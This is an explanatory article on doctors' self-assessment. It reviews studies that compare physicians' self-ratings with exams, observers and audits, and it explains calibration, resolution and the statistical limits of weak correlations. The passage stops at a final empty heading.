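# Physicians' self-assessment: why overall self-ratings fail and how judging one's work in the moment differs

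## What doctors' self-assessment is and how its accuracy is measured

Self-assessment in medicine is a doctor's judgement of their own knowledge, skill or performance. Doctors make such judgements when they choose a course, prepare for an appraisal or consider referring a patient. For several decades, researchers have compared these judgements with exam scores, observers' ratings and audits of patient records, and have mostly found weak agreement. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, two Canadian researchers in medical education, have argued since 2005 that noticing during a case that something may be going wrong is a more useful skill than rating oneself accurately.

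### What regulators expect of doctors

Doctors need to know their own weaknesses to meet their professional duties. The UK regulator, the General Medical Council, requires doctors in its standard *Good medical practice* to "recognise and work within the limits" of their competence, consult colleagues where appropriate, and refer a patient to another practitioner when this serves the patient's needs.

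The rules on continuing professional development, the learning that qualified doctors must do to stay competent, also rely on self-assessment. Under the General Medical Council's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation guide*, doctors base this learning on their daily work and on what they think they will need in future. The Council sets no quota of points, because the learning has to fit each doctor's practice. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Core principles for continuing professional development* (2023) make doctors responsible for identifying and prioritising their own learning needs, although an appraiser must discuss and agree the goals with them.

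Australian doctors write a development plan before each year's learning begins, but the Medical Board of Australia does not specify what should go into it. According to the Board's *Health Ministers green-light CPD changes* (2021), the value of a plan lies in the thinking behind it, and writing one should help doctors consider their strengths and weaknesses. A Board spokesperson similarly told InSight+ (2026) that the plan should help a doctor identify gaps in knowledge or skill. But a doctor who cannot see a gap will not write it into the plan. The scheme partly guards against this. The Board's *What do I need to do?* prescribes 50 hours a year, of which 25 must be spent reviewing performance and measuring outcomes, and only 12.5 have to be spent on reading, lectures and similar activities.

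Most state medical boards in the United States require credits in continuing medical education, and doctors choose the activities that earn them. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, JAMA, 2006) pointed out that everything from choosing courses to relicensing and specialty certification depends heavily on doctors' ability to work out what they need to learn. Under the American Board of Medical Specialties' *Standards for Continuing Certification* (2021), in force since January 2024, each specialty board must also test its doctors' knowledge, judgement and skills and give them feedback that identifies their gaps. Some critics would prefer that taking part in courses be enough. *The Role of Specialty Certification in Career-Long Competence*, an essay defending the boards, opposes them partly on the ground that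 doctors' self-evaluations are too limited to replace independent tests.

The assumption seems to be general rather than specific to these three countries. In a 2019 lecture, *Self-Regulation of Professional Practice*, Eva said that every health profession whose regulatory documents he had looked at treated self-assessment as a cornerstone. He compared the underlying model, in which professionals find their gaps, fill them and repeat the process for the rest of their careers, to the instructions on a shampoo bottle.

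### Two kinds of judgement

"Self-assessment" is a loose term, and two of its meanings need separate names. A global self-assessment is an overall judgement of one's ability in a field, made apart from any particular task, as when a doctor asks herself "How skilled am I as a sonographer?" Self-monitoring is a judgement, made during or just after a particular task, of whether one is getting it right, as when the same doctor, while scanning a patient's abdomen, asks how confident she is in this scan. Both examples come from *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2026). *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* (Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson, 2020) puts the self-monitoring question more directly, as whether one needs to check.

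Some judgements fall between overall self-ratings and judgements made in the moment. In his lecture, Eva described asking students at McMaster University how many questions they would get right on a progress test, a recurring exam whose format they knew well. Their estimates were poor before the test and better, though still not good, after it. The later estimates drew on fresh experience of particular questions but still covered the whole test, so interpreting a study's headline result requires knowing exactly what people were asked to judge.

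The terms "self-assessment" and "self-monitoring" also have other uses that can mislead. Specialty societies run "self-assessment programmes", but these are tests that doctors take on their own, so the scores are outside evidence rather than the doctors' own judgements of themselves. In social psychology, "self-monitoring" is an unrelated personality trait, which *Do Chameleons Lead Better?*, a meta-analysis of research on leadership, defines as people's willingness and skill in adjusting the image they present to others.

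### Comparing a self-rating with an outside measure

Researchers gauge the accuracy of self-assessment by comparing it with an external measure, such as a test score, an observer's rating or an audit of the doctor's charts. In *Measuring Self-assessment*, Ward, Gruppen and Regehr (2002) reviewed 67 studies from medicine and the rest of higher education and found that 41 used the same basic design. Each person in a group rates themselves and also receives a score from an expert or a test. The researchers then correlate the two sets of scores across the group and treat the correlation as a measure of how well its members judge themselves.

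A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the scores rise with the self-ratings in a perfect straight line. At zero, there is no straight-line relationship between them, and below zero, doctors who rate themselves more highly tend to do worse. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in the scores that goes along with variation in the self-ratings, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16%.

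The number is about standing relative to colleagues. Suppose every doctor in a group overrates herself by exactly 20 points out of 100. The correlation is then a perfect 1, because the best doctor still gives herself the highest mark and the worst the lowest, even though every one of them is wrong about her own score. Other designs can catch this. Of the studies that Ward and colleagues collected, 27 compared the group's average self-rating with an outside standard, which does reveal overrating, and 16 counted how often self-ratings and expert ratings matched. (Some studies did more than one of these things.)

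The external measure is often an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through a series of timed stations and carry out a clinical task at each, while an observer scores them against a checklist. Many stations use a standardised patient, an actor trained to present a particular case in the same way to every candidate, so that differences in scores reflect the candidates more than the patients. Researchers can also use standardised patients outside an exam. One study in the review by Davis and colleagues sent them to trainee doctors who were not supposed to realise that the patient was an actor.

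In the ultrasound study by Hautz and colleagues, Swiss medical students who had just finished a course in abdominal ultrasound each completed six of twelve stations, examining a different structure at each one, such as the spleen, the gall bladder or the left kidney. A certified examiner gave them up to 50 points per station for how they handled the probe, instructed the patient, performed the examination and explained the images. Immediately after each station, the students rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they had done the task well. These ratings are self-monitoring. If the researchers had instead asked the students once, before the first station, how good they were at ultrasound, the answers would have been global self-assessments, which could have been compared with the same scores.

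### Calibration and resolution

The accuracy of a doctor's confidence can be measured in two separate ways, as calibration and as resolution. Calibration is how closely the doctor's average confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. Resolution is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

For example, a doctor might judge ten cases, five with 90% confidence and five with 70% confidence. She gets four of the first five right and one of the second five. Her calibration is poor because her average confidence is 80% but she is right only 50% of the time, which makes her overconfident by 30 percentage points. Her resolution is still good, because she is right in 80% of the cases where she is more confident and 20% of those where she is less confident. Pairing each of her five right answers with each of her five wrong ones also shows her good resolution.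 Of the 25 pairs, she is more confident in the right answer in 16, more confident in the wrong answer in one, and equally confident in both in eight.

Now give the same ten cases to a colleague who states 50% confidence every time and also gets five right. His calibration is perfect and his resolution is nil. His confidence is no help at all in finding the patients he has misjudged. (Ten cases would be far too few to measure either property in a real doctor. The students whom Tweed and colleagues studied answered 150 questions in each test.)

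A correlation across doctors compares one doctor with another, so it does not measure calibration or resolution, which compare a doctor's confidence with her own record.

Measuring calibration also requires confidence ratings that correspond to rates of success. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, point out that nobody can say whether a "somewhat confident" doctor is overconfident, because the phrase does not correspond to any particular rate. They would have doctors state percentages. Tweed and colleagues object that clinicians do not think in percentages when they decide whether to act. Their own scale has four steps, each tied to what the person would do next. The steps range from an answer that is effectively a guess, where the student would need to consult someone or a reference before considering any response,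 to one the student would act on without consulting anybody. This scale can show resolution, since answers on the higher steps ought to be right more often, but it gives no percentage to compare with the share of right answers. It therefore seems better suited to learning when doctors would check their work than to telling a doctor how overconfident she is.

Fraundorf and colleagues link calibration and resolution to different decisions. Calibration matters when a doctor asks whether she knows enough to treat the patients she sees, or has to look things up or get more training first. Resolution matters when she has to choose among cases or topics, such as which patients need further thought or which course to take. Tweed and colleagues note that too much certainty leads a doctor to act without checking, while too little causes delay because she checks every time.

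In practice a doctor often needs both. Suppose the doctor with the ten cases asks a colleague for help whenever her confidence falls below 75%. She asks about five cases, including four of her five errors. If she asks only when her confidence is below 60%, she asks about none, and all five errors go uncaught. Her resolution is the same under both rules, but only the first cut-off suits her inflated confidence ratings. She can't know where to set the cut-off until somebody tells her how often she is right.

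Researchers disagree about whether overconfidence or failing to spot difficult cases does more harm. According to Fraundorf and colleagues, some worry most about overconfidence, because doctors often get no adequate feedback on a wrong diagnosis that might lower their confidence. The patient recovers anyway, goes to another hospital or dies. Eva and Regehr think doctors seldom need to know how good they are overall, and that it matters more to spot the particular case that calls for slowing down. Fraundorf and colleagues suspect that both abilities are valuable. They add that the disagreement may persist partly because some researchers have not recognised that the two abilities have separate measures.

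### Judging and acting

A doctor's awareness that she may be wrong helps a patient only if she acts on it. Psychologists therefore separate monitoring, which is judging one's own knowledge, from control, which is acting on that judgement. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens developed this framework, and Fraundorf and colleagues apply it to a doctor deciding whether to keep a patient or refer them. She monitors when she tries to recall the relevant facts or similar patients she has treated. She exercises control when she goes ahead with treatment, looks something up or sends the patient to a specialist. Monitoring in this sense is broader than self-monitoring because it also includes global self-judgements, which a doctor might act on by signing up for a course.

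A doctor can judge her knowledge correctly and still carry on without help, or spend the year's study hours on a subject she has already mastered. People are more likely to seek help when they are less confident, but Fraundorf and colleagues cite experiments in which some did not seek it even when their confidence was low. Asking for help takes time and can lower peers' and supervisors' opinion of the person asking. Learners also tend to practise what interests them, however well they already know it, which is a problem for any system that lets doctors choose their own courses. Studies using the three designs that Ward and colleagues found in nearly all of the literature would not detect either problem, because they compare ratings with scores and do not record what anyone did next.

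## Reviews comparing doctors' self-ratings with outside measures

### Reviews before 2006

Researchers pooled such comparisons for students well before they did for doctors. *Student self-assessment in higher education* (Falchikov and Boud, 1989) combined 44 studies comparing the marks students gave themselves with the marks their teachers gave them. The students were studying medicine, law, engineering, psychology and several other subjects. The average correlation was 0.39, meaning that students' own marks accounted for about 15% of the variation in their teachers' marks.

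Correlations in individual studies ranged from almost none to very strong. Ward and colleagues give the range as −0.05 to 0.82, while Davis and colleagues give the lower figure as 0.05. Falchikov and Boud found closer agreement in better-designed studies, advanced courses and science subjects. Some of the weak agreement therefore seems to come from the research rather than the students, and 0.39 is a poor guide to any particular group.

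In 1991 Gordon reviewed 18 studies from the health professions. Ward and colleagues report that, in these studies, correlations between self-ratings and outside measures of factual knowledge ranged from 0.02 to 0.65. In the six studies where people rated their overall performance over an extended period, the highest correlation was only 0.32. Six of the 18 studies had also been in the earlier meta-analysis, so the two reviews are not fully independent evidence.

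### The 2006 review

Both reviews dealt largely with people still in training. Davis and colleagues wanted to know about doctors, so they accepted a study only if at least half its participants were practising doctors, residents (doctors in specialist training) or similar professionals such as nurse practitioners. The study also had to compare participants' self-ratings with a well-described outside measure and come from the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, Australia or New Zealand, which have similar requirements for training and continuing education. They left out studies of medical students, studies that compared one self-report with another, and studies of doctors' beliefs about a patient's condition. If a study included teaching, they used only the comparison made before it.

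Davis and colleagues searched five databases up to July 2006, screened 725 articles, read 30 in full and kept 17. Eight of the 17 covered only doctors in training, so the review is less about experienced doctors than its title suggests. Three studies used two outside measures each, making 20 comparisons in total. Davis and colleagues judged that 13 of these showed little, no or an inverse relationship between self-ratings and the outside measure, and seven showed a positive one.

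Davis and colleagues counted comparisons rather than averaging the correlations, because the studies measured such different things that an average would have been hard to interpret. In one study, surgeons and their residents both rated the surgeons' teaching. In another, residents predicted their exam scores. The outside measures included OSCEs, chart audits, multiple-choice tests and patients' opinions. But a count gives a study of 12 residents the same weight as a study of 414 paediatricians and gynaecologists, and it does not show how strong each relationship was, so the individual studies are more informative.

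### Studies with weak or inverse results

*Impact of educational intervention on confidence and competence* (Leopold, Morgan and colleagues, 2005) reports on 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took a course on injecting the knee joint. Before any teaching, each of them injected a model knee with electronic sensors that detected whether the needle was in the right place. Greater confidence was weakly associated with worse performance (r = −0.25). Men were more confident than women, and physicians more confident than the other practitioners, but neither group performed better.

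Leopold and colleagues then randomly assigned the participants to a printed manual, a video or hands-on instruction. All three groups improved by about the same amount. After the course, the correlation between confidence and performance was no longer negative, but it was still weak, at 0.24. Confidence correlated much more strongly, at 0.72, with participants' ratings of their own injections. Evidently, people's confidence and self-ratings can agree with each other while both agree poorly with where the needle went.

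In *The validity of general practitioners' self assessment of knowledge*, Tracey, Arroll and colleagues (1997) asked a random sample of general practitioners in Auckland to rate their knowledge of 20 problems common in general practice on a nine-point scale. Three months later, 67 of the doctors completed a true-false test on thyroid disorders that endocrinologists and working general practitioners had helped write. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.42. This result is compatible with no relationship, but also with one as strong as the average for students in 1989. For the diabetes test, which 56 doctors completed, the correlation was 0.21.

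The testing conditions might have explained the weak relationship. The doctors had taken the tests at home, months after rating themselves, and the researchers could identify their answers. So Tracey and colleagues repeated the study with 60 different doctors at the start of a course on sexually transmitted diseases. These doctors took the test anonymously, under uniform conditions and with no delay between the rating and the test. The correlation was again 0.19. None of the three results is statistically significant on its own, but together they make a strong relationship unlikely.

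Some of the doctors who thought they knew a subject well scored badly, and others who thought they knew little scored well.

Tracey and colleagues found only one earlier study of general practitioners. In that study, Jansen and colleagues added up doctors' self-ratings across eight areas and found slightly higher correlations, 0.30 with a performance test and 0.29 with a written test. Tracey and colleagues therefore wondered whether doctors might judge their general competence a little better than their knowledge of one subject. Larger reviews have since suggested the opposite.

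Stern and colleagues (1995) had 62 American internal medicine residents rate their skill at judging medical research and then appraise a journal article that experts had already assessed. Davis and colleagues report a weak correlation, 0.15, between the residents' self-ratings and their performance. Only 52% of the eligible residents took part, and those who didn't may have judged themselves better or worse.

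### Studies with positive results

Self-ratings did better in a survey about smallpox. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Americans worried that somebody might release smallpox deliberately, and few doctors would have seen a case. In *Diagnosing smallpox*, Woods, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) surveyed 178 primary care and emergency doctors at a large academic medical centre. The doctors rated how comfortable they were diagnosing the disease and worked through written cases with photographs.

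Doctors who rated themselves as more comfortable made better diagnoses. Their odds of doing well, meaning the chance of doing well divided by the chance of not doing so, were 2.2 times those of doctors with lower comfort ratings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.3). An odds ratio of 1 would mean that comfort made no difference.

Fernandez and colleagues (2004) found a stronger relationship among 48 American family doctors and general internists. The doctors rated their language skills and their effectiveness with patients from other cultures, and Spanish-speaking patients reported on how the doctors communicated with them. The odds ratio was 5.25, with a confidence interval of 1.59 to 17.27, so the true relationship could be fairly modest or extremely strong. Davis and colleagues found it unclear how the researchers had calculated the odds ratio.

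Doctors may judge their Spanish more accurately than their knowledge of the thyroid. A doctor whose Spanish is poor will often discover this during the consultation, when she or the patient cannot understand the other. Nothing comparable happens when she holds a mistaken belief about a blood test.

### What the count of 13 to 7 is worth

At least one of the seven positive comparisons looks misplaced. In *Physician Characteristics and the Recognition of Depression and Anxiety in Primary-Care* (1994), Robbins and colleagues studied 55 doctors who were treating 600 patients. The doctors rated their own sensitivity to hidden emotions, and the researchers examined how well they recognised depression and anxiety. Davis and colleagues count the association as positive, yet they also report that doctors who rated their sensitivity higher were significantly less accurate in their diagnoses. Moving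 the study to the other group leaves six positive comparisons and 14 others.

Other cases favour the doctors. Ireton and Sherman's 1988 study of 41 residents counts as positive, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 between the residents' self-ratings and their teachers' ratings. Parker, Alford and Passmore's 2004 study of 311 residents counts as negative because no correlation between predicted and actual exam scores exceeded 0.3. But in a group of 311, even a correlation of 0.15 would be statistically significant. "Little relationship" fairly describes such a result, but it does not mean no relationship.

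The smallpox survey raises a similar problem. If its odds ratio compares the more comfortable half of the doctors with the less comfortable half, a standard conversion gives a correlation of about 0.2, almost exactly what Tracey and colleagues found. (If the odds ratio instead describes the effect of one step on the comfort scale, the correlation would probably be higher.) The relationships in the two studies may therefore be about equally strong, yet one counts as a success for self-assessment and the other as a failure, partly because a sample of 178 gives a clearer statistical signal than one of 67.

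Half the studies had 50 participants or fewer, and only three had more than 100. With samples this small, "no significant correlation" is a very weak finding. In a study by Fox and colleagues (2000), 22 newly qualified British doctors rated their clinical skills and then took an OSCE. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a correlation of 0.39, the average in the 1989 meta-analysis, would not have been significant.

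Fox and colleagues' study also appears on both sides of the count. The same 22 doctors' self-ratings agreed well with their supervisors' ratings but showed no significant correlation with their OSCE scores. The supervisors had seen more of the doctors' work, which favours that comparison, but there was little variation between their ratings and the doctors' own, and the researchers did not test the agreement statistically. If supervisors and doctors both give mostly middling marks, the marks will match even if neither group can tell the better doctors from the worse.

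Some of the 13 negative comparisons are evidence that doctors overrate themselves, which is a different error from the poor ranking indicated by a correlation near zero. For example, Barnsley and colleagues (2004) found that 30 junior doctors in Australia scored lower than their confidence ratings suggested on all seven practical skills tested.

Blinding was rare too. An examiner who knows how highly a doctor rates herself may let that affect the score, which could produce false agreement. Davis and colleagues mention blinding in one study in the text of their review, but in three in their tables. They also found that nine studies did not usefully describe the people who declined to take part. Participation was as low as 38% in the largest study, in which paediatricians and gynaecologists assessed possible signs of child sexual abuse.

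The exact count therefore deserves little weight. Several comparisons could reasonably be reclassified, though not all in the same direction. Even with these corrections, the literature would not show that doctors judge themselves well. The positive results are mostly modest or imprecise, and the better negative studies, such as the one from Auckland, are consistent with at most a weak to moderate relationship between self-ratings and outside measures. Davis and colleagues concluded that doctors have a limited ability to assess themselves, which seems right for the overall self-ratings that make up most of their evidence.

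### Why the review barely tests self-monitoring

The conclusion does not apply to judgements that doctors make while treating a patient. Davis and colleagues sorted the studies into predictive, summative and concurrent groups. In the six predictive studies, doctors rated how well they would do on a later test. Nine studies were summative, and in seven of these doctors assessed themselves in general terms, for example on their competence in critical care.

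In this review, "concurrent" self-assessment means identifying one's current learning needs, not monitoring oneself while working. The review classes the Auckland study as concurrent, even though three months passed between the doctors' ratings and their first test. The only other concurrent study, by Amery and Lapwood (2004), involved 17 British general practitioners with extra training in children's palliative care. The doctors rated their confidence and learning needs in 19 areas, and researchers compared these ratings with needs that emerged from the doctors' diaries. The doctors recognised their needs in biomedical subjects but missed eight of the 11 most important needs, in areas such as ethics, communication and coping. These results are useful for judging whether doctors can plan their own education, but they don't show whether doctors notice when a particular case is going wrong.

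The rule against studies of doctors' beliefs about patients, read strictly, would also exclude some studies of self-monitoring. For example, a researcher might ask a doctor for a diagnosis and then for her confidence in it, and her answer is partly a belief about the patient. Davis and colleagues had good reason to limit their review, since they were interested in self-ratings of competence, but Eva and Regehr regard judgements like this doctor's as more useful.

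Two of the 17 studies involved judgements of a task just completed. One was the knee-injection study, though its −0.25 correlation comes from a questionnaire about confidence rather than from participants' ratings of the injection they had just given. In the other, by Biernat and colleagues (2003), 12 residents saw a standardised patient with dementia and then completed a checklist of what they had done. Their ratings agreed with the observers' on six of seven general items but on none of the 17 specific items. This result is discouraging for self-monitoring, but the sample was too small to settle the matter, and the researchers applied no statistical tests to the specific items.

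### Reviews and large studies since 2006

Later work has estimated the accuracy of doctors' and students' self-ratings more precisely, but the estimates are not much higher. This work has also shown that people sometimes underrate themselves.

*Self and peer assessment of pediatricians, psychiatrists and medicine specialists* (Violato and Lockyer, 2006), published the same year as the JAMA review, compared the self-ratings of 304 specialists with 2,306 ratings by their colleagues. Everyone used the same 38 items, which removes one common objection to such comparisons. Doctors whose colleagues rated them in the lowest quarter overrated themselves by 30 to 40 percentile ranks, and those in the highest quarter underrated themselves by about as much.

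The relationship between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings must have been weak. The average doctor in the lowest quarter is at about the 12th percentile. If self-ratings were unrelated to colleagues' ratings, these doctors would on average place themselves near the 50th percentile, about 38 percentile points too high, and their actual error was close to that. This pattern doesn't show whether the weakest performers are also especially unable to judge themselves. Colleagues can be wrong too, particularly about consultations they never see.

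Davis and colleagues had declined to calculate an average correlation for doctors, but a set of meta-analyses by Blanch-Hartigan (2011) provides one for medical students' self-assessment. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) reports the mean correlation as 0.22, across 30 results from 4,057 participants. This average for students is close to the results from the Auckland doctors.

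Zell and Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses from education, sport, work, medicine and other fields, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and measured performance. The correlation for medical skills was somewhat lower but close to the 0.26 for vocational skills, so there is little sign that people in medicine are unusually bad at judging their own abilities. The highest correlation was 0.63, for competence in a language. Zell and Krizan attribute this partly to constant feedback and clear standards, which fits the favourable result for doctors with Spanish-speaking patients.

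They also compared broad and narrow self-ratings. In seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, ratings of a specific ability correlated with performance at 0.28 on average, and global ratings at 0.18. Narrowing the question therefore helps somewhat, contrary to the suggestion from Auckland. A doctor's rating of her skill at reading chest X-rays may be more informative than her rating of her skill as a doctor, but it is still an overall judgement and a rather weak guide.

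Zell and Krizan found that in four meta-analyses, including Blanch-Hartigan's, self-ratings made after a task were hardly more accurate than those made before it (0.29 against 0.27). This seems to conflict with the idea that people judge themselves better in the moment. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing views of themselves may affect how they experience the task. For example, someone who thinks she is bad at statistics may find a statistics test hard even when she does well on it.

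The finding is evidence against the simple theory that any recent experience will correct a doctor's opinion of herself. But the figures are correlations across people, so they do not measure resolution. A doctor could be much less sure of the answers she got wrong than of those she got right, and still have a poor idea of how her total score compares with her colleagues' scores.

Zell and Krizan's averages are fairly rough. The same study could appear in more than one meta-analysis, and a meta-analysis with 1,122 participants counted as much as one with 125,308. Zell and Krizan also did not test whether the differences between types of rating were statistically significant. These problems are unlikely to hide a close relationship between self-ratings and outside measures, because all but one of the 22 meta-analyses produced an average correlation between 0.09 and 0.39.

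#### Residents and training milestones

Some recent studies of residents have found better agreement. In the United States, training programmes rate residents every six months on "milestones", descriptions of the behaviour expected at successive stages of training. Many now have residents rate themselves on the milestones too. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Differences between resident self-assessments and faculty-assessments on Anesthesiology Milestones and associated factors*, tried a Chinese version at a Beijing hospital. They collected 88 pairs of ratings from 64 anaesthesia residents and a committee of eight senior anaesthetists. Neither side saw the other's ratings.

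Agreement on the total score was 0.55, measured by an intraclass correlation, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when one side consistently gives higher marks. So 0.55 is much better than the roughly 0.2 found in the studies of knowledge, for several possible reasons. The descriptions tell residents and their raters what each level means, and residents probably receive some feedback from those raters. The group also mixed second-year and third-year residents. If everybody expects third-year residents to be further along, that alone will produce some agreement.

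The ratings were still too imprecise to replace the committee's judgement of an individual. On average, the residents gave themselves 120 points and the committee gave them 114, but any one resident's self-rating could be expected to fall anywhere from 56 points below the committee's total to 68 points above it. The single item with the lowest agreement (0.22) was residents' attention to their own well-being, which a committee may not be well placed to judge.

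Xu and colleagues cite one study of anaesthesia residents that found strong agreement on an earlier version of the milestones, and another in which residents rated their clinical performance lower than the faculty did. They describe the findings in surgery, ophthalmology, emergency medicine and family medicine as conflicting. Milestones seem to suit self-assessment better than a vague question about competence does, but a programme can't assume that its own residents will rate themselves accurately.

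#### Underrating and gender

In *Gender Differences in Medical Students' Self-Assessment*, Handke and Friederichs (2026) found that underrating was the main error among 165 students at Bielefeld, Germany, whom they followed through up to three rounds of a 200-question progress test. Before each test, the students predicted the percentage of questions they would get right in five areas of medicine. The predictions and scores were on the same scale, and the scores didn't depend on an examiner's opinion.

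Nearly all the students did better than they had predicted. Women underestimated their scores by an average of about 4 to 29 percentage points, depending on the area and semester, and men by about 3 to 19. After adjusting for semester and test score, Handke and Friederichs found that women's predictions were 3.7 to 6.1 points further from their scores than men's. They compare this gap to the amount students usually learn in a semester.

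Students with higher scores were also less accurate. For every extra 10 points on the test, the gap between prediction and score grew by about 4 to 6 points. Since nearly everyone predicted too low a score, this suggests predictions rose only about half as fast as scores. The test covers the whole medical degree at the level of the final state exam, and these students were in their first three years. They may have predicted low scores because they were thinking about how much they had yet to learn. These results don't show that practising doctors also underrate themselves, or that good doctors are generally worse judges of their own ability.

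The study reports the size of the errors rather than correlations, so it does not show whether women were worse than men at judging their rank among classmates. If most of the women underrated themselves by a similar amount, the problem would be easier to fix, because telling them the usual error would correct most of it.

Other research finds that women rate themselves lower without performing worse. *Rethinking the impostor phenomenon*, a review of reviews, includes a 2020 review by Vajapey and colleagues in which men in medicine reported more confidence than women in 24 of 31 studies. The 2020 review found no evidence of an objective difference in skill, though most of the evidence was low-grade. *Gender Differences in Self-Assessment Among Clerkship Medical Students* (2026), a study of American students on a psychiatry placement, found that self-ratings differed by gender although academic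 and clinical performance was equivalent. If such differences persist after qualification, letting doctors choose their own training would lead some women to work on weaknesses they do not have, while more confident men would see less reason to study even where they have gaps.

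## What weak correlations can and cannot show

A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between doctors' self-ratings and their scores might mean that doctors know little about their own ability. It might also mean that the scores measure ability poorly, or that a correlation is the wrong statistic for the question. Ward and colleagues argued in 2002 that the usual research design was flawed enough to cast doubt on the conclusion that doctors judge their own ability poorly. Colliver, Verhulst and Barrows criticised the same design in 2005.

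### Unreliable outside measures

The outside measure is often a senior doctor's opinion, and senior doctors disagree with each other. Reliability describes how consistent a measure is, from 0, when scores are pure chance, to 1, when they contain no chance error. Ward and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Harrington and colleagues in which supervisors assessed trainees at the end of an orthopaedic placement. The average reliability between supervisors was only 0.27. The supervisors had seen the trainees in different settings, doing different work, and had to remember it after a long placement. In another study, experts all judged the same short interview with a standardised patient, and reliability was 0.70.

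Chance errors weaken a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of outside measure)

Suppose the true correlation between self-ratings and ability is 0.5, and both measures have a reliability of 0.6. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.6, so the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Taken at face value, this would mean that self-ratings account for 9% of the variation in ability, when the true figure is 25%.

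Researchers can also run the formula backwards to estimate what the correlation would be without the errors. In a 1996 study of interviewing skills, Regehr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between students' and experts' judgements. Ward and colleagues report that it rose to 0.58 after correction for the experts' unreliability. (A reliability of 0.70 would give only 0.51, so the researchers presumably used a different figure or corrected the results in another way.)

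Correcting for an examiner's errors is fair, since they are not the doctor's fault, but correcting for errors in the self-ratings is more questionable. A doctor whose opinion of her own skill changes from week to week for no good reason is assessing herself badly, and removing this inconsistency makes her look better at self-assessment than she is. In the example above, correcting only the outside measure raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.39, well short of 0.5.

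A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. In one 1989 study, supervisors' ratings of surgical trainees' cognitive achievement correlated at only 0.55 with the trainees' scores on a national exam. Ward and colleagues also cite evidence that supervisors put more weight on knowledge than students do. A student who judges her manner with patients correctly may seem to overrate herself if her supervisor is mainly marking what she knows, and the formula can't correct for that difference.

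### Scales, narrow groups and outliers

People also use rating scales differently, so a 5 can mean something different to each person. Ward and colleagues imagine four students who each rate themselves 5 out of 7, while an expert rates them 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best student rates the other three 4, 3 and 2, and the worst rates them 6.5, 6 and 5.5. All four students rank the whole group correctly, but their self-ratings seem useless on their own because they are all the same.

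In 1998, Martin and colleagues tried to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Family practice residents interviewed a standardised patient and rated their own performance, then rated four videotaped interviews of varying quality. The researchers recalculated each resident's self-rating relative to the marks the resident had given the videos. This did not improve the residents' agreement with experts, so different uses of the scale don't seem to have been hiding accurate self-assessment in that study.

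A narrow range of ability also lowers correlations. The doctors in a study are often much more alike than doctors in general, for example when they are all residents in the same year of one programme. Suppose self-ratings correlate with ability at 0.5 among all doctors. In a group whose abilities are half as spread out, with the same amount of error in the self-ratings, the correlation will be about 0.28. This is a reason not to apply results from a very uniform group to the whole profession. A narrow range is a weaker explanation for a low correlation when a study samples ordinary practising doctors, as the Auckland study did, because the range in the sample should be close to the range among the doctors a regulator oversees.

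A single correlation can also misrepresent most of the people in a group. In another of Ward and colleagues' invented examples, 100 of 120 people rate themselves with perfect accuracy, ten good performers greatly underrate themselves, and ten poor ones greatly overrate themselves. The correlation is only 0.236, which most researchers would take as a sign of poor self-assessment, although five-sixths of the group made no error. The example is extreme, and Ward and colleagues don't suggest that real groups look like this. But 120 people who all judge themselves rather badly could produce the same correlation, and the two groups would need very different help.

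### Do the weakest performers overrate themselves most?

Many researchers believe that poor self-assessment is concentrated among the worst performers. The best-known evidence comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In four studies, they tested undergraduates on humour, logic or grammar and asked them to estimate their rank among other students. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

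In the grammar study, 84 students took a test of 20 questions. The bottom quarter got 9.2 right on average but thought they had got 12.9. The top quarter estimated their scores quite accurately, at 16.9 against a true 16.4, but underestimated their rank, apparently because they thought other students had done as well as they had. After marking five classmates' tests some weeks later, the top quarter raised their estimates of their rank. The bottom quarter marked the same tests less accurately and did not lower their estimates.

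Kruger and Dunning explain this by arguing that producing a right answer and recognising one often require the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and fail to notice. Kruger and Dunning don't expect the problem everywhere, because a bad golfer can see where the ball went, and people who know no Slovenian don't imagine they can translate it.

They tested this explanation in their fourth study. After 140 students took a test of ten similar logic problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half a short packet that taught them how to solve such problems. The other half spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. All the students then went through their own answers and marked which they thought were right. Students in the bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 problems. Within that group, the trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly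 on average, compared with 3.5 for the untrained. The trained students also lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

This is good evidence that knowing how to solve a problem helps people find their mistakes, but weaker evidence about doctors' everyday self-assessment. All ten problems had the same form, so a student with one mistaken idea could get nearly every answer wrong without suspecting it, then find all the errors after one short lesson. Doctors' mistakes are probably more varied.

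Medical researchers have found a similar pattern. Parker's 311 residents, from 13 American family medicine programmes, predicted their exam scores by marking a point on a line. The quarter who scored lowest were the worst at recognising their learning needs. Hodges, Regehr and Martin (2001) reanalysed the data on the family practice residents who had watched the four videos and concluded that the least skilled interviewers did not know they lacked skill. Davis and colleagues considered results like these perhaps the most worrying in their review.

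### Regression to the mean

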